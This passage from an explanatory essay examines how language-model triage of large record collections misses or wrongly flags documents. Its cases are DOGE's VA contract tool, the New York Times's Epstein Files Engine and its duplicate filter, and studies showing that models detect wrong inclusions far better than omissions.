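One contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The model answered "not found" for every detail in the first pass, then flagged the contract anyway, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". Lavingia had given the model the option to answer "N/A" for contract modifications, but not for contracts whose details it could not find.

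These documented errors are false flags and wrong values. ProPublica gives examples but no overall rate, so the tool's precision is unknown. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and VA later canceled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. The tool may not have caused those cancellations, since VA was already canceling contracts before Lavingia arrived.

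No published account gives the number of omissions, meaning wasteful contracts that the tool failed to flag. About 74,000 of VA's contracts were not on the list. If 1% of those were wasteful, the tool missed 740. Omissions may explain why the model flagged very few contracts for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), although it was instructed to flag them. Procurement experts told ProPublica that such details rarely appear in a contract's first pages. VA may also have had few such contracts.

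DOGE staff seem to have noticed some omissions, because the final instruction included three corrections "based on past analysis errors", all of which told the model to flag more. Lavingia guessed that a colleague had found an earlier version not "aggressive enough". A team that has to read every false flag tends to narrow its instruction, as with the lunch invitations, but at VA other people had to deal with the false flags, and the instruction became broader.

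Lavingia's defense was that VA staff checked the results. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," Lavingia told ProPublica, adding that no contract ended without human review. According to ProPublica, VA also said its employees reviewed everything on the munchable list before deciding what to cut.

If that is true, it answers only the complaint about false flags. Lavingia described delivering the list with "munchable at the top and then the others below", so VA did receive the unflagged contracts, but below the flagged ones, where a hurried reader was least likely to look. VA also said it was reviewing all 76,000 contracts. A careful review of them all would find contracts the tool had failed to flag, but it would also make the tool largely unnecessary.

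The staff may also have been unable to check much, because reading a contract and working out whether a hospital needs it takes time. Before Lavingia arrived, VA employees sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), which summarizes a report by VA's inspector general, describes officials receiving 1,049 contract actions on February 21, 2025, with less than 11 hours to review them, get approval and report back. Some offices didn't finish, and one director said that VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway.

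All of this happened about a month before the tool existed, so it can't show how staff treated the tool's list. *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the inspector general also found that the terminations generally met the requirements. But officials can follow all the rules when they end a contract that patients need.

Lavingia also said that staff later corrected the wrong contract values. They may have, but VA checked values poorly elsewhere. In May 2025 it told Congress that a single contract action was worth more than $21 billion, when the real figure was about $74 million. Bureaucracy Times attributes this error to a faulty dashboard and officials who didn't know contracting terms, and doesn't mention Lavingia's tool. *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026) reports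 that VA initially valued the contracts it ended at a total of $120.9 billion.

Another DOGE employee made similar choices at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research and museums. The employee gave ChatGPT short descriptions of 1,162 grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and stay under 120 characters, according to court exhibits published by ACLS (2026), a federation of scholarly societies that sued over the grant cuts. The employee testified that they had not defined DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it, the Miami Herald reported. The words "at all" also meant that even a slight connection could justify a yes.

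The agency ended more than 1,400 grants. In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled against the government in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. She wrote that the process rested on "abbreviated spreadsheet descriptions and a binary ChatGPT prompt", as quoted in Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros*.

### Instructions that define news

An expert could have told Lavingia which contracts support patient care. "Newsworthy" is harder to define because reporters who know the same beat disagree about it. Newsrooms still have to try to define it if they want a model to send reporters tips from legislative or council records, as CalMatters does in California with its Digital Democracy project.

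Hagar and colleagues, whose system looked for newsworthy uses of AI in journalism, published their full instruction. It used four criteria: timeliness, impact on many people, potential for controversy, and whether a general audience could understand the item. The last counted double. They tested drafts of the instruction on articles they had already sorted, then revised the wording after looking at the failures.

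Three of the researchers then rated 75 items from 1 to 5, and the team compared each model's ratings with their average. Depending on the model, 14% to 46% of the ratings matched the average exactly, and 72% to 92% came within one point. Coming within one point is a weak test, because someone who answered 3 every time would pass it for every average between 2 and 4. The models also rated items higher than people did, so a cutoff of 4 would probably let through more items if a model rated them than if an editor did.

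Agreement was lower in the week of live news, when o3, the best model from the first test, came within one point of a single reporter's score on only 47% of items. Their average scores were close, at 3.27 for o3 and 3.47 for the reporter, even though they often disagreed on individual records. Part of the drop probably comes from comparing o3 with one reporter, whose ratings vary more than an average of three people's. The first results may also have looked better than they should because the researchers drew those test articles from the same collection they used while drafting the instruction.

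Some of the disagreement seems to come from the instruction. The model gave high ratings to vague items such as "AI-driven investigative tools", while the reporter wanted to know which newsroom had done what. None of the four criteria required such details. The instruction included the question "Is it new?", but the model processed one article at a time and had no record of what the reporter already knew. Four of the 20 items in the reporter's sample were duplicates. Still, the system found three items that were new to the reporter and that the reporter and the system both rated highly.

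The choice of criteria can reverse the result for a single record. Consider this invented entry from a city council's minutes:

> Item 14. Third one-year extension of the street-sweeping contract with Harlow Services, without new bids. Annual price rises from $240,000 to $410,000. Approved 7–0 without discussion.

A reporter on a daily paper might write, "Flag items that affect many residents, caused disagreement, or would interest a general reader." A model following this instruction would probably not flag a street-sweeping contract that leaves service unchanged, drew no objections, and would interest few general readers.

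An investigative reporter might write, "Flag any contract that the council extended without competing bids or at a price more than 25% higher than before." Item 14 meets both conditions, with a price increase of 71%. But this instruction would exclude a two-hour shouting match over a mural, which the daily reporter would want.

Both instructions are reasonable for the people who wrote them, but the first causes problems when a team uses it to look for corruption. A model that looks for controversy will find matters that someone has already objected to, and people who arrange a crooked contract try to make sure nobody objects. Bachrach and Baratz made a similar point about issues that are never openly contested. The second instruction works only if the old price is in the text. If the minutes gave only the new price, the model would also need last year's minutes.

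A newsroom that wants both kinds of story should run both instructions and keep the results separate, so each reporter can judge whether the instruction relevant to them is working.

### Drafting and testing an instruction

A good instruction describes what a record has to show and leaves as little as possible to the meaning of one word. The team's first version was "flag any record that mentions a payment to an official", which would miss bribes paid as school fees. A better draft might read:

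> Answer YES if the record shows money, goods or services going to a public official, or to a relative, school, charity or company connected with one. The attached list gives officials' names and known relatives. Answer UNSURE if the text is garbled or incomplete, or if you cannot tell who benefited. Otherwise answer NO. Quote the words that support your answer.

The list matters because a school invoice may name only the child. The quotation lets a simple program check that the words appear in the record, and a person can review any record that fails.

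A list of suspicious words is a poor substitute for a description of what to look for. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz released a list of more than 3,400 science grants that he said promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist" propaganda. One was for a study of how mint plants evolved. ProPublica's reporters concluded that it was listed because its application used the word "diversify" about plants and "female" about a young scientist on the team.

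When the reporters ran the list through a language model themselves, they told it not to guess if it wasn't sure. That is a good instruction as long as a person reads the records the model leaves unclassified. If the team files those records with the rejected ones, the instruction will create more omissions.

To test the draft instruction, two people should label the same records separately, without seeing the model's answers, and settle their disagreements before counting any of the model's answers as errors. They need one set of perhaps 200 records for drafting, which they can reuse as often as they like, and a second set for the test. Nobody should adjust the wording to fit the second set, because the results would then no longer show how well the instruction works on unfamiliar records.

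Finding enough relevant records is the hard part. To find 100 by reading at random, the team would have to read about 8,300 records, which would take 139 hours, so in practice it will gather them from tips, searches and earlier cases. Records found these ways are probably easier to recognize than the ones nobody knows about, so the test will tend to overstate recall, but it is still useful for comparing instructions. The team can draw the irrelevant records at random, which lets it estimate the workload.

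Suppose the test set has 100 relevant and 1,000 irrelevant records, and the team compares a yes-or-no instruction with one that allows "unsure".

| Instruction and answer | Relevant records | Irrelevant records |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yes or no: yes | 80 | 10 |
| Yes or no: no | 20 | 990 |
| With unsure: yes | 76 | 8 |
| With unsure: unsure | 14 | 12 |
| With unsure: no | 10 | 980 |

Adding the extra answer raises recall from 80% to 90% if people read the records marked unsure, but lowers it to 76% if they don't.

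At these rates, the full collection of a million records would contain about 13,500 unsure ones, made up of 14% of the 12,000 relevant records and 1.2% of the 988,000 others. About one in eight would be relevant, compared with one in 490 if the team read excluded records at random. The total reading would grow from about 19,500 records to 30,600, or from two weeks to a little over three. These figures are rough because the 1.2% rate comes from only 12 irrelevant records out of 1,000. The true number of irrelevant unsure records could easily be anywhere from 6,000 to 21,000.

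A model may also answer with confidence when it shouldn't, as with the ceiling lifts. In GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), Brandon Roberts, one of the ProPublica reporters who examined the VA tool, recommends starting with all the ways a system can fail and working backward. His advice is for reporters investigating such tools, but it also suits a team testing its own tool.

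The team can give the model a blank page, a page of garbled text and a contract that stops mid-sentence, and check that the model answers "unsure" each time. The team can also take a record that the model flags correctly and move the key passage to the end. If the answer changes to "no", the program is probably cutting off the end of the text or the model is giving too little weight to the later pages.

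Running the same instruction twice also reveals doubtful records, as it did in the review of gaze research. Records that get a yes in one run and a no in the other belong with those marked unsure.

In 2023, reporters at ProPublica and the Salt Lake Tribune used a language model to search Utah's disciplinary reports on mental health professionals for sexual misconduct. They gave the model confirmed cases and keywords, and two reporters then checked every result against licensing records. This careful approach protected them well against wrongly flagged reports. To also learn which cases the model misses, a team doing the same should leave some of its confirmed cases out of the instruction and see whether the model finds them.

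The team will probably change the wording again once people start reading and find too many irrelevant records, such as lunch invitations. Before adopting a tighter version, the team should test the old and new versions on labeled records that weren't used to write either one, and count how many relevant records each misses. If it adopts the new version, it should apply it to the whole collection, because otherwise whether a record is selected depends on when the model read it.

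## Searching a large release by asking questions

The team applies its revised instruction to every record in its collection, but a search agent reads only the records its searches return. What people see therefore also depends on how the model turns their question into database searches.

The New York Times built such an agent, the Epstein Files Engine, for the Justice Department's January 2026 release. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes its design, how reporters used it, and a test of one of its parts. The Times counted 1.1 million emails in the release, along with about 200,000 images and over a thousand recordings. Two weeks after the release, about 24 journalists had reviewed roughly 3% of the material, according to The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files*, which summarizes a Times article.

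### One question, step by step

The published example begins with a reporter who wants to know what the files contain about one person and how much of that is still unreported. Nguyen and colleagues removed the person's name. If a reporter typed only a name, the Engine would treat it as the same question.

The model wrote three searches in SQL, a standard language for querying databases. The first returned Justice Department pages whose text contained the person's name or a variant the model had supplied, excluding pages that a duplicate detector called Diff had marked as copies. The second searched for the name in the Times's archive. The third searched for it in a feed of other outlets' headlines about Epstein, to see whether competitors were pursuing the same lead.

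The model then combined the results into one report, which cited documents and had a section on existing coverage. The Times told its reporters to treat the Engine's reports as fallible and not to trust any statistical claim from it. Reporters had to check every finding against the cited documents and add original reporting before anything was ready to publish.

The caution about statistics makes sense given how the searches work. If a reporter asks how often someone wrote to Epstein, the count will include copies that Diff missed. It will leave out emails that Diff wrongly marked as copies and emails that don't contain the person's name in a form the model searched for.

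That last problem affects more than counts. Epstein's emails are full of typos, text recognition adds more, and people often refer to each other by initials or nicknames. The BBC learned from a listener that Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former Prince Andrew, appeared to have shared confidential documents with Epstein while serving as a trade envoy. The listener had been searching the files for initials, shortened names and places, according to the Reuters Institute, which interviewed editors at five newsrooms and investigative outlets. A model could try the same variants and might generate more of them than a hurried reporter would, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many the Engine usually tried or how many pages it missed.

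The comparison with earlier coverage can go wrong in two ways. The headline search misses a rival's story that names the person only in the body, so the Engine may present old information as new. A reporter will probably discover this with a little checking. The model may also treat a new detail as old because the Times once published something similar, and the reporter may then never open the page.

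### Whose names reporters asked about

In *AI isn't just a tool. It's a team sport* (Nguyen, 2026), the Engine's lead author recalls running the first version on one computer on February 1 and asking colleagues in the newsroom for questions. One asked what was new about Woody Allen, another asked about Noam Chomsky, and questions about the Clintons and their foundation followed. Reporters could use the Engine themselves from February 9.

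Between then and mid-June, more than 100 journalists asked it 4,500 questions. Nguyen and colleagues count roughly 60 targeted reports, at least 20 of which contributed to published articles. That is a high rate, partly because reporters tend to ask about people who are already newsworthy. In December, Nguyen put the totals at "hundreds" of users and "dozens" of stories.

Kirsten Danis, a senior investigations editor at the Times, told the Reuters Institute that the team began with about 30 names and a set of key questions, drawn from years of reporting on Epstein. The Guardian gave each reporter specific targets before the release, and the BBC divided the work among its existing beats, such as royalty, business and politics. These are sensible ways to start on three million pages, but someone whom no reporter had linked to Epstein was unlikely to be the subject of an early question. Danis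 said "the real challenge is finding the unknowns."

Asking only about officials the team already suspects can greatly reduce recall. Suppose the team of four uses a search agent on its million records, and 9,000 of the 12,000 relevant records concern those officials. If the agent finds 80% of the records about anyone the team asks about, the team gets 7,200, a recall of 60%. A perfect agent would raise this to 75%. The other 3,000 records concern officials nobody has thought to ask about, and a better model won't find them unless the team asks different questions.

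Recall is the sum over all subjects of *w* × *q* × *r*, where *w* is a subject's share of the relevant records, *q* is the chance that somebody asks about it, and *r* is the share of its records that the search finds when they do. Developers usually try to improve *r*, but for an obscure subject *q* may be close to zero, in which case improving *r* hardly raises recall.

Follow-up questions help because the Engine's reports on a person included who else appeared alongside them. If the team's first reports mention officials who account for 1,000 of the remaining 3,000 records, and the team asks about those officials too, it gains another 800 records and recall rises to 67%. It still misses officials with no visible link to anyone on the original list, along with any separate scheme they ran, which might be the bigger story.

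Nobody outside the Times can tell what share of users' questions to the Engine began with a name, because the messages are confidential. Nguyen and colleagues describe only the kinds of questions, based on written reports and requests in a Slack channel.

### The case for asking questions

Nguyen and colleagues argue that keyword search favors people who already know the subject. A reporter new to Epstein doesn't know which company, house or assistant to search for. With the Engine, such a reporter could start with a vague idea and get cited pages to follow up within minutes. Reporters used it to look for unreported transactions, build timelines of contact between two people, and find euphemisms in Epstein's messages. In one case the Engine searched for the author of an anonymous document by finding similar writing on pages where the author's name wasn't blacked out. Reporters may also have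 asked it things they would hesitate to ask a colleague or editor.

This argument is most convincing for euphemisms. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study missed documents because they didn't think to search for "unfortunate situation", and a model can suggest dozens of such phrases in seconds. The argument is less convincing for names, because the published search matches text, and a reporter who typed the same name and variants into an ordinary search tool would get many of the same pages. For names, the Engine's advantages were speed, the suggested variants and the automatic comparison with earlier coverage.

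The published stories show that the Engine was useful. One reporter supplied questions about a prominent figure in British politics, the Engine answered each with citations, and the Times published the story days later. But we don't know whether reporters would have missed these stories without the Engine, because nobody gave the same assignment to similar reporters using keyword search. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they also never tested the Engine without the archive and the headline feed. A newsroom can't reasonably be expected to run a controlled experiment in the middle of a big story, but a few old assignments would make a decent test now.

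The Times has since used the approach on other collections, including about 155,000 pages of UFO documents from seven countries, and has moved it into a general tool called News Agent. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool*, notes that the usage figures come from the Times's own team and that there is no independent measure of the tool's accuracy. Only the Engine's duplicate detector has published error rates.

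### How the duplicate detector works

The release contains many copies of the same documents. In *Powerful people, random redactions*, Fowler and Diaz (2026) found six versions of one Justice Department presentation, each with different information blacked out. If nobody filters out the copies, a reporter who asks about a name may get the same email chain twenty times. The copies can also crowd out other pages, since a model can read only a limited amount of text for one answer.

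Diff compares two pages by their text and by their appearance. For the text, it uses an embedding, a list of 384 numbers calculated so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For the appearance, it compares the brightness of neighboring areas of the page and stores the results as 64 ones and zeros. Two scans of the same page will mostly match on this measure even if one is fainter or has a lower resolution.

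Each comparison gives a similarity, with 1 for a perfect match. For two pages that both have text and an image, Diff combines them as follows:

score = (text similarity + visual similarity + 1) / 3

The added 1 keeps the formula defined for blank pages, but it also raises scores. Two pages with a similarity of only 0.5 on both measures would score 0.67. The Times treated two pages as duplicates when they scored at least 0.92, so the two similarities had to add up to at least 1.76. If two pages looked identical, a text similarity of 0.76 was enough.

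This would be a problem for the team's school invoices. Two invoices from one school differ only in the child's name, the date and the amount, so a detector like Diff might well treat them as copies, although each could be evidence of a separate bribe.

Pages with all their text blacked out are easier to separate from readable copies than partly redacted pages are. When a page has no text left, its text similarity to any other page counts as zero and the formula's divisor changes. Its score against a readable copy can be at most 2 / (√2 × √3), or about 0.82, which is below the threshold. Partly redacted copies keep most of their words and their layout. Nguyen and colleagues say these pairs often score close to the threshold, so some will fall on each side of it.

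### How many pages the filter may have hidden

After the rush, Nguyen and colleagues tested Diff on the 2,683,926 pages of the January release. They matched each page with its nearest neighbor and drew 400 pairs, with extra pairs from around the threshold. One person labeled each pair as exact duplicates, near-duplicates or distinct pages. Only exact duplicates counted as correct matches. Two copies of a page with different redactions were near-duplicates, so matching them counted as an error.

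At the threshold of 0.92, 28% of the pages Diff marked as duplicates were copies (precision), and Diff marked 86% of all copies (recall). Low precision here means that the filter removes pages that aren't copies, whereas in most triage it means that people waste time on irrelevant records.

According to the published counts, Diff scored 82,417 pages at 0.97 or higher and another 547,899 between 0.92 and 0.97, for a total of 630,316 marked pages, or 23% of the release. If 28% of the marked pages were true duplicates, about 454,000 were not.

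| Threshold | Pages marked | True duplicates | Other pages marked | Duplicates not marked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.97 | 82,417 | 53,000 | 30,000 | 152,000 |
| 0.92 (used) | 630,316 | 176,000 | 454,000 | 29,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.97 to 0.92 caught roughly 120,000 more duplicates, but it also wrongly marked about 420,000 more pages as duplicates. Suppose a question is about a name that appears on 1,000 pages typical of the release. At 0.92, the filter removes about 235 of them, of which 66 are duplicates. At 0.97, it removes about 31, of which 20 are duplicates. The 0.97 threshold would therefore leave 46 more duplicates in the results, along with 158 more pages that aren't duplicates.

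These estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for precision is 21% to 35%, which means between about 410,000 and 498,000 pages were wrongly marked. The main results exclude pairs the labeler was unsure about, which represent 18% of the sampled population and are mostly blank or fully redacted pages. Precision would be 21% if all of these pairs were counted as distinct and 43% if all were counted as duplicates, in which case about 359,000 pages would be wrongly marked.

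The recall figure is even less certain. Among pairs below the threshold, 1.4% were true duplicates. Most of these pairs came from a group in which 150 sampled pairs represented more than two million pages, so the estimate of missed duplicates depends on about two pairs. The confidence interval for recall therefore runs from 69% to 100%.

The published search drops marked pages, but reporters didn't necessarily lose access to 454,000 pages. The example doesn't show whether Diff marked both pages of a pair or only one. If the pages formed pairs and the system kept one of each, the search would have dropped about 227,000 pages that weren't duplicates. If a form appeared fifty times with different dates, the search could drop 49 of those versions. The model also wrote new searches for each question and may not always have used the filter. Reporters had other ways to search the files as well.

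The filter and the name match can also combine to hide every copy of a page. For example, a release might contain two copies of a memo, with the person's name blacked out in the first but readable in the second. If Diff marks the second as a duplicate, the search drops it. The search also misses the first, because its text doesn't contain the name, so the reporter can't tell from the results that the memo exists. The presentation that Fowler and Diaz found had six versions. If a name were readable in only one of them and the system kept one version at random, there would be a one in six chance of keeping the version with the name.

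Nobody has measured how many relevant pages the Engine missed this way. Many of the wrongly marked pages were probably repeated forms and other routine paperwork without news value. But wrongly marking a sworn statement that has one more visible line than another copy would be the same kind of error, and that statement could be worth a story.

Times staff set the threshold by hand during the first rush, in response to reporters' comments on the quality of the answers. This kind of feedback is likely to favor a filter that removes too much, because reporters will complain about seeing the same email three times but can't complain about a page they never saw. The team's lunch invitations had the same effect on its instruction.

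Nguyen and colleagues make good use of the near-duplicates elsewhere, pointing out that comparing two versions of a page can reveal what one redaction hid, and that comparing a form filled in on different dates can show what changed. A search tool can get these benefits without filling the results with copies if it groups similar pages instead of dropping them, showing one page with a note such as "5 similar pages". It should search all the versions for the name before it groups them. A program can also compare the text of two matched pages and hide one only if all its words appear in the other. This rule will keep some true copies because of scanning errors, but a reader can skip a copy in seconds.

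### What other newsrooms used

The Miami Herald, whose reporter Julie K. Brown revived the Epstein case in 2018, loaded the files into two existing products, Google's Pinpoint and Everlaw, according to the Reuters Institute. Pinpoint is a document search tool for journalists that reads scans and transcribes recordings, and Everlaw is a document review platform for lawyers. Brown used her long knowledge of the case to suggest angles, while colleagues who knew less about it treated the files as a big record dump and looked for their own stories. The Guardian used an internal system called Giant, which offers keyword search and filters by file type.

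Reporters who run a keyword search themselves know which words they tried and how many results came back. They can still overestimate how much of the relevant material they have found, as the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study did. When an agent does the searching, the model chooses the words, and a reporter who sees only the finished report doesn't know whether it tried, for example, a person's initials.

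Skilled searchers can find a lot with plain keywords. Ravin Sampat, an editor at the BBC, described avoiding words such as "investment" and searching for terms that business leaders use less often, because these return fewer pages. This saves time, but a reporter who relies on it will miss deals that people discussed in ordinary terms.

Pinpoint can also extract the names of people and organizations from documents, which partly solves the problem of unknown names. Datashare, a free tool from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, does the same. A reporter can compare the extracted names with those already investigated and ask about the rest. This makes it easier to find an overlooked person who appears on 300 pages, but someone who appears on only two will still be hard to notice among thousands of other names.

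The Times has a second tool, Cheatsheet, which looks like a spreadsheet and applies a chosen task, such as classifying or summarizing, to the rows of a dataset. Reporters using it don't depend on finding the right search query. Online Journalism Awards' *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism* describes how reporters used it to score more than six million words of Donald Trump's speeches for rambling, fixation and profanity. Because the model processes the data row by row, a reporter can inspect low-scoring passages as well as high-scoring ones. This costs more for larger collections, but a newsroom could use an agent to explore a release in the first week and then have a model label the most promising parts record by record.

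Some useful checks don't involve searching. In an interview carried by WSHU (2026), Stephen Fowler of NPR described downloading and sorting the first batch of files, then counting the pages and documents to see whether anything was missing. Asking an agent a question won't reveal that a batch never loaded, because the agent will answer from the files that did.

Few newsrooms could build something like the Engine. CNTI's *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism* (2026), a research summary from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, concludes that custom tools are more valuable than off-the-shelf ones because each investigation is different. It also lists money, technical skill and language among the barriers. CJR observed that the disorderly release gave the best-resourced outlets an advantage, and that the Miami Herald relied on wire copy for many of its online stories in the first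 days. A newsroom that can't hire engineers has more reason to care whether small models on ordinary computers are good enough.

### What a citation can verify

In *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025) tested three small models on two document collections. The models ran on a laptop with 24 GB of memory, which lets reporters keep sensitive documents off other companies' servers. One collection held 64 articles and reports about the environmental impact of AI, and the other held 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen, Scotland, including legal filings, permits, building designs and letters.

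Here the model chose the questions. It summarized the collection from headers and short extracts, planned five to seven lines of inquiry, and searched for each one. It then wrote reports that were supposed to include a citation for every claim, scored them, and merged the passing reports into a final brief. The researchers checked the claims in the individual reports one by one.

The best model, Qwen 3 14B, did well on these checks. The cited passages supported 95% of its claims on the first collection and 98% on the second, and all its citations pointed to real passages. It also followed its own search plan completely. Yet on the golf course documents, the search agents concentrated on building plans and permits and overlooked other material that might have been valuable. There were only 292 documents, which a person could go through in a few days. A model can get a perfect score for following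 its plan even if the plan leaves out the most interesting documents.

These models are small and old by now, and current ones should plan better. But a plan based on a summary will still tend to follow the collection's main themes, because those are what a summary contains. Letting the model choose the questions removes the reporters' hunches about famous names, and may replace them with a bias toward the topics that take up the most pages.

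Merging the reports into a brief could also introduce errors. On the golf course documents, Qwen added two severe false claims and an invalid citation at this stage. The system had no step for correcting errors, so mistakes in the individual reports passed into the brief too. A reporter should therefore check the brief against the original documents, even after checking the reports it came from.

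A citation lets a reporter check that a document exists and supports the sentence attached to it. The reporter can also read the rest of the document for context, which matters when a misreading could link a living person to Epstein's crimes. George Zornick, an editor at the Guardian, warned the Reuters Institute that AI can overstate such connections. Most leads at the Times did not pass verification. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the standard worked, and it probably did keep false claims out of the newspaper.

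Checking citations doesn't show what the search missed, though. Suppose a report cites three emails in which a banker declines Epstein's invitations. All three citations may be accurate, but the search may have missed a fourth email, in which the banker accepts, because it uses only initials. A reporter who reads the three cited emails closely will still think the banker always declined.

A negative answer is harder to check because there is no document to cite. If an agent reports that it found no payments to a certain official, the reporter needs to see which names and spellings the model tried, which collections it searched, and how many pages each filter removed. Suppose the log shows that 412 pages contained the name, the duplicate filter removed 97 of them, and the model read 60 of the remaining 315. The reporter then knows that 352 of the pages went unread, and can open some of them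 before writing that the files show no payments.

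## Why neither the model nor the reader notices what is missing

A reporter whose search agent finds no payments may ask the agent whether it missed anything. The team of four could give its 20,000 flagged records to a second model and ask it to correct any mistakes. Both checks take little effort, but they are much better at catching records that were wrongly included than records that were missed.

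A checker reviewing the selected records can challenge one that doesn't belong, such as a lunch invitation. An omitted record isn't among them, so the checker can find it only by searching the collection again, even if it never misjudges a record.

Checking the flagged pile therefore improves precision but leaves recall unchanged or lowers it. Suppose a second model removes 86% of the irrelevant records and keeps all the relevant ones. Precision rises from 50% to 88%, while recall stays at 83%. If the model also wrongly removes 5% of the relevant records, recall falls to 79%, but the pile still looks much cleaner than before.

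### Listing everything and judging one thing at a time

Searching again works better with some questions than with others. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models list everything that qualifies with how well they judge items one at a time. In the simplest test, a model saw 15 English words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". It either listed all the words that fit or answered yes or no about each word in a separate request. The rules were mechanical, so a program could score the answers.

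The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). A perfect score is 1, and the team's original selection would score 0.63. "Reasoning" means the model works through intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Listing all the words | Judging each word |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 3B (small) | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (large) | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.67 | 0.93 |
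| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 0.96 | 1.00 |

A model writing a list selects the next word and when to stop, and it may never evaluate some of the words. Asking a separate question about each word makes the model evaluate all of them. Reasoning probably closed the gap because it let the model go through the words one by one before writing the list.

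Asking for a tick or a cross beside every word in a single response raised Qwen2.5 14B's score from 0.40 to 0.53, compared with 0.76 for separate questions. The 3B, 7B and 14B models all scored about 0.98 or higher when asked instead to turn the rule into a few lines of code, which a computer then applied.

These escapes require a compact rule. Chen and colleagues also had models write software tests, which check whether a program does what its description asks. The Qwen models were fairly good at judging individual programs, but the tests they wrote for one standard set of problems accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs. Most of the faulty tests specified wrong results, and some required things the description never mentioned. Reasoning narrowed Claude Opus 4.8's gap between judging and test-writing from 0.27 to 0.10, but it didn't help GPT-5.1.

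None of these scores estimates recall in triage, because word lists, answer keys and software tests aren't document collections. Emails are longer than words, and people disagree about what emails mean. But the results support the team's practice of applying its instruction to each record separately. They also fit the review of gaze research, in which both models found fewer eligible papers when given all the records at once.

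The software tests suggest that a model asked to draft the triage instruction may also add conditions nobody wanted. If it turns "payments to officials" into "invoices that name an official", the instruction excludes the school fees before the search starts. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem in software by throwing out any set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct. Wrong rejections fell from 58% or more to about 5% or less, although most of the test sets were thrown out. The team can likewise reject any draft instruction that misses its confirmed cases.

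### What a reviewing model catches

Chen and colleagues then planted mistakes in 240 answer keys, each listing the words that share a particular meaning. They took the correct answers from WordNet, a database of English words. In one version of each key they added two wrong words, and in another they removed two right ones. The models had to correct the keys.

Qwen2.5 7B caught 71% of the planted wrong words but restored only 10% of the deliberately omitted ones. The 14B model caught 86% and restored 15%. These two models therefore caught wrong words at six to seven times the rate at which they restored missing ones. The 72B model restored 38% of the missing words, which lowered the ratio to 2.3. But it also proposed more than five unsupported words for each key that was already complete, so it seems to have found more of the missing words largely by guessing more.

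GPT-5.1 looked better still at first, but it often proposed additions to lists that were already complete. In a version with mechanical rules and all 15 words in view, it caught 94% of the wrong inclusions and 64% of the omissions, but proposed additions to 54% of the complete lists. On the keys from WordNet, it restored 57% of the missing words and proposed additions to 84% of the complete keys.

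Chen and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first and conclude that the model detected omissions no more often than it raised false alarms. That seems a little harsh, because naming the exact missing word is harder than proposing any word, and some of the additions may be real synonyms that WordNet lacks. Still, if the team's reviewing model flags something as missing, the team learns very little until it knows how often the model does the same with a complete set.

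Repeating the search and combining the answers didn't solve the problem either. In one test, the combined lists from ten attempts contained at most 55% of the correct answers, and when the same model filtered out the wrong ones, the result was no better overall than a single attempt.

Some evidence also comes from real use, in a system that wrote school test questions. An automated grader attributed 316 faulty answer keys to missing answers and 33 to wrong answers. With each round of self-review, missing answers became more common and wrong ones rarer. This is the expected pattern, but the grader was unreliable. When it regraded failed questions of this type, it failed only 25% of them again.

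### Finding a gap with both versions in view

A reviewer of flagged records can't see the excluded ones. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can identify omissions when they also have the full original. It gave 14 models a complete document and a copy with about 10% of it removed, and asked what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code.

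The best average score was 0.71, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The top score was 0.96 on number sequences but only 0.40 on code. When Fu and colleagues inserted sentences from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tried scored about 0.99 on poems and at least 0.86 on code. The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for triage, where only one record in 490 may have been excluded.

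Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss gaps because of attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on different parts of its input. A gap contains no text for the mechanism to pick out. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by about 36% on average. This result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Placeholders wouldn't fix triage either, because anyone who could mark the gaps would already know where they were.

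These scores are old. AbsenceBench's official website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed 2025 models in its top places in June 2026. Newer models would probably do much better on the poems if they compared them line by line, as GPT-5.1 seems to have done with the word lists. Exact text doesn't require a model, though, because an ordinary file-comparison program finds every missing line in well under a second.

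### Notes that leave out a fact

A program can't compare a summary with its source in this way, because a summary is supposed to use different words and leave things out. This matters to the team whenever someone reads the model's summary of a contract instead of the contract. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar case in medicine, where software drafts a doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation. A second model, called a "judge", usually checks the note against the transcript and reports problems.

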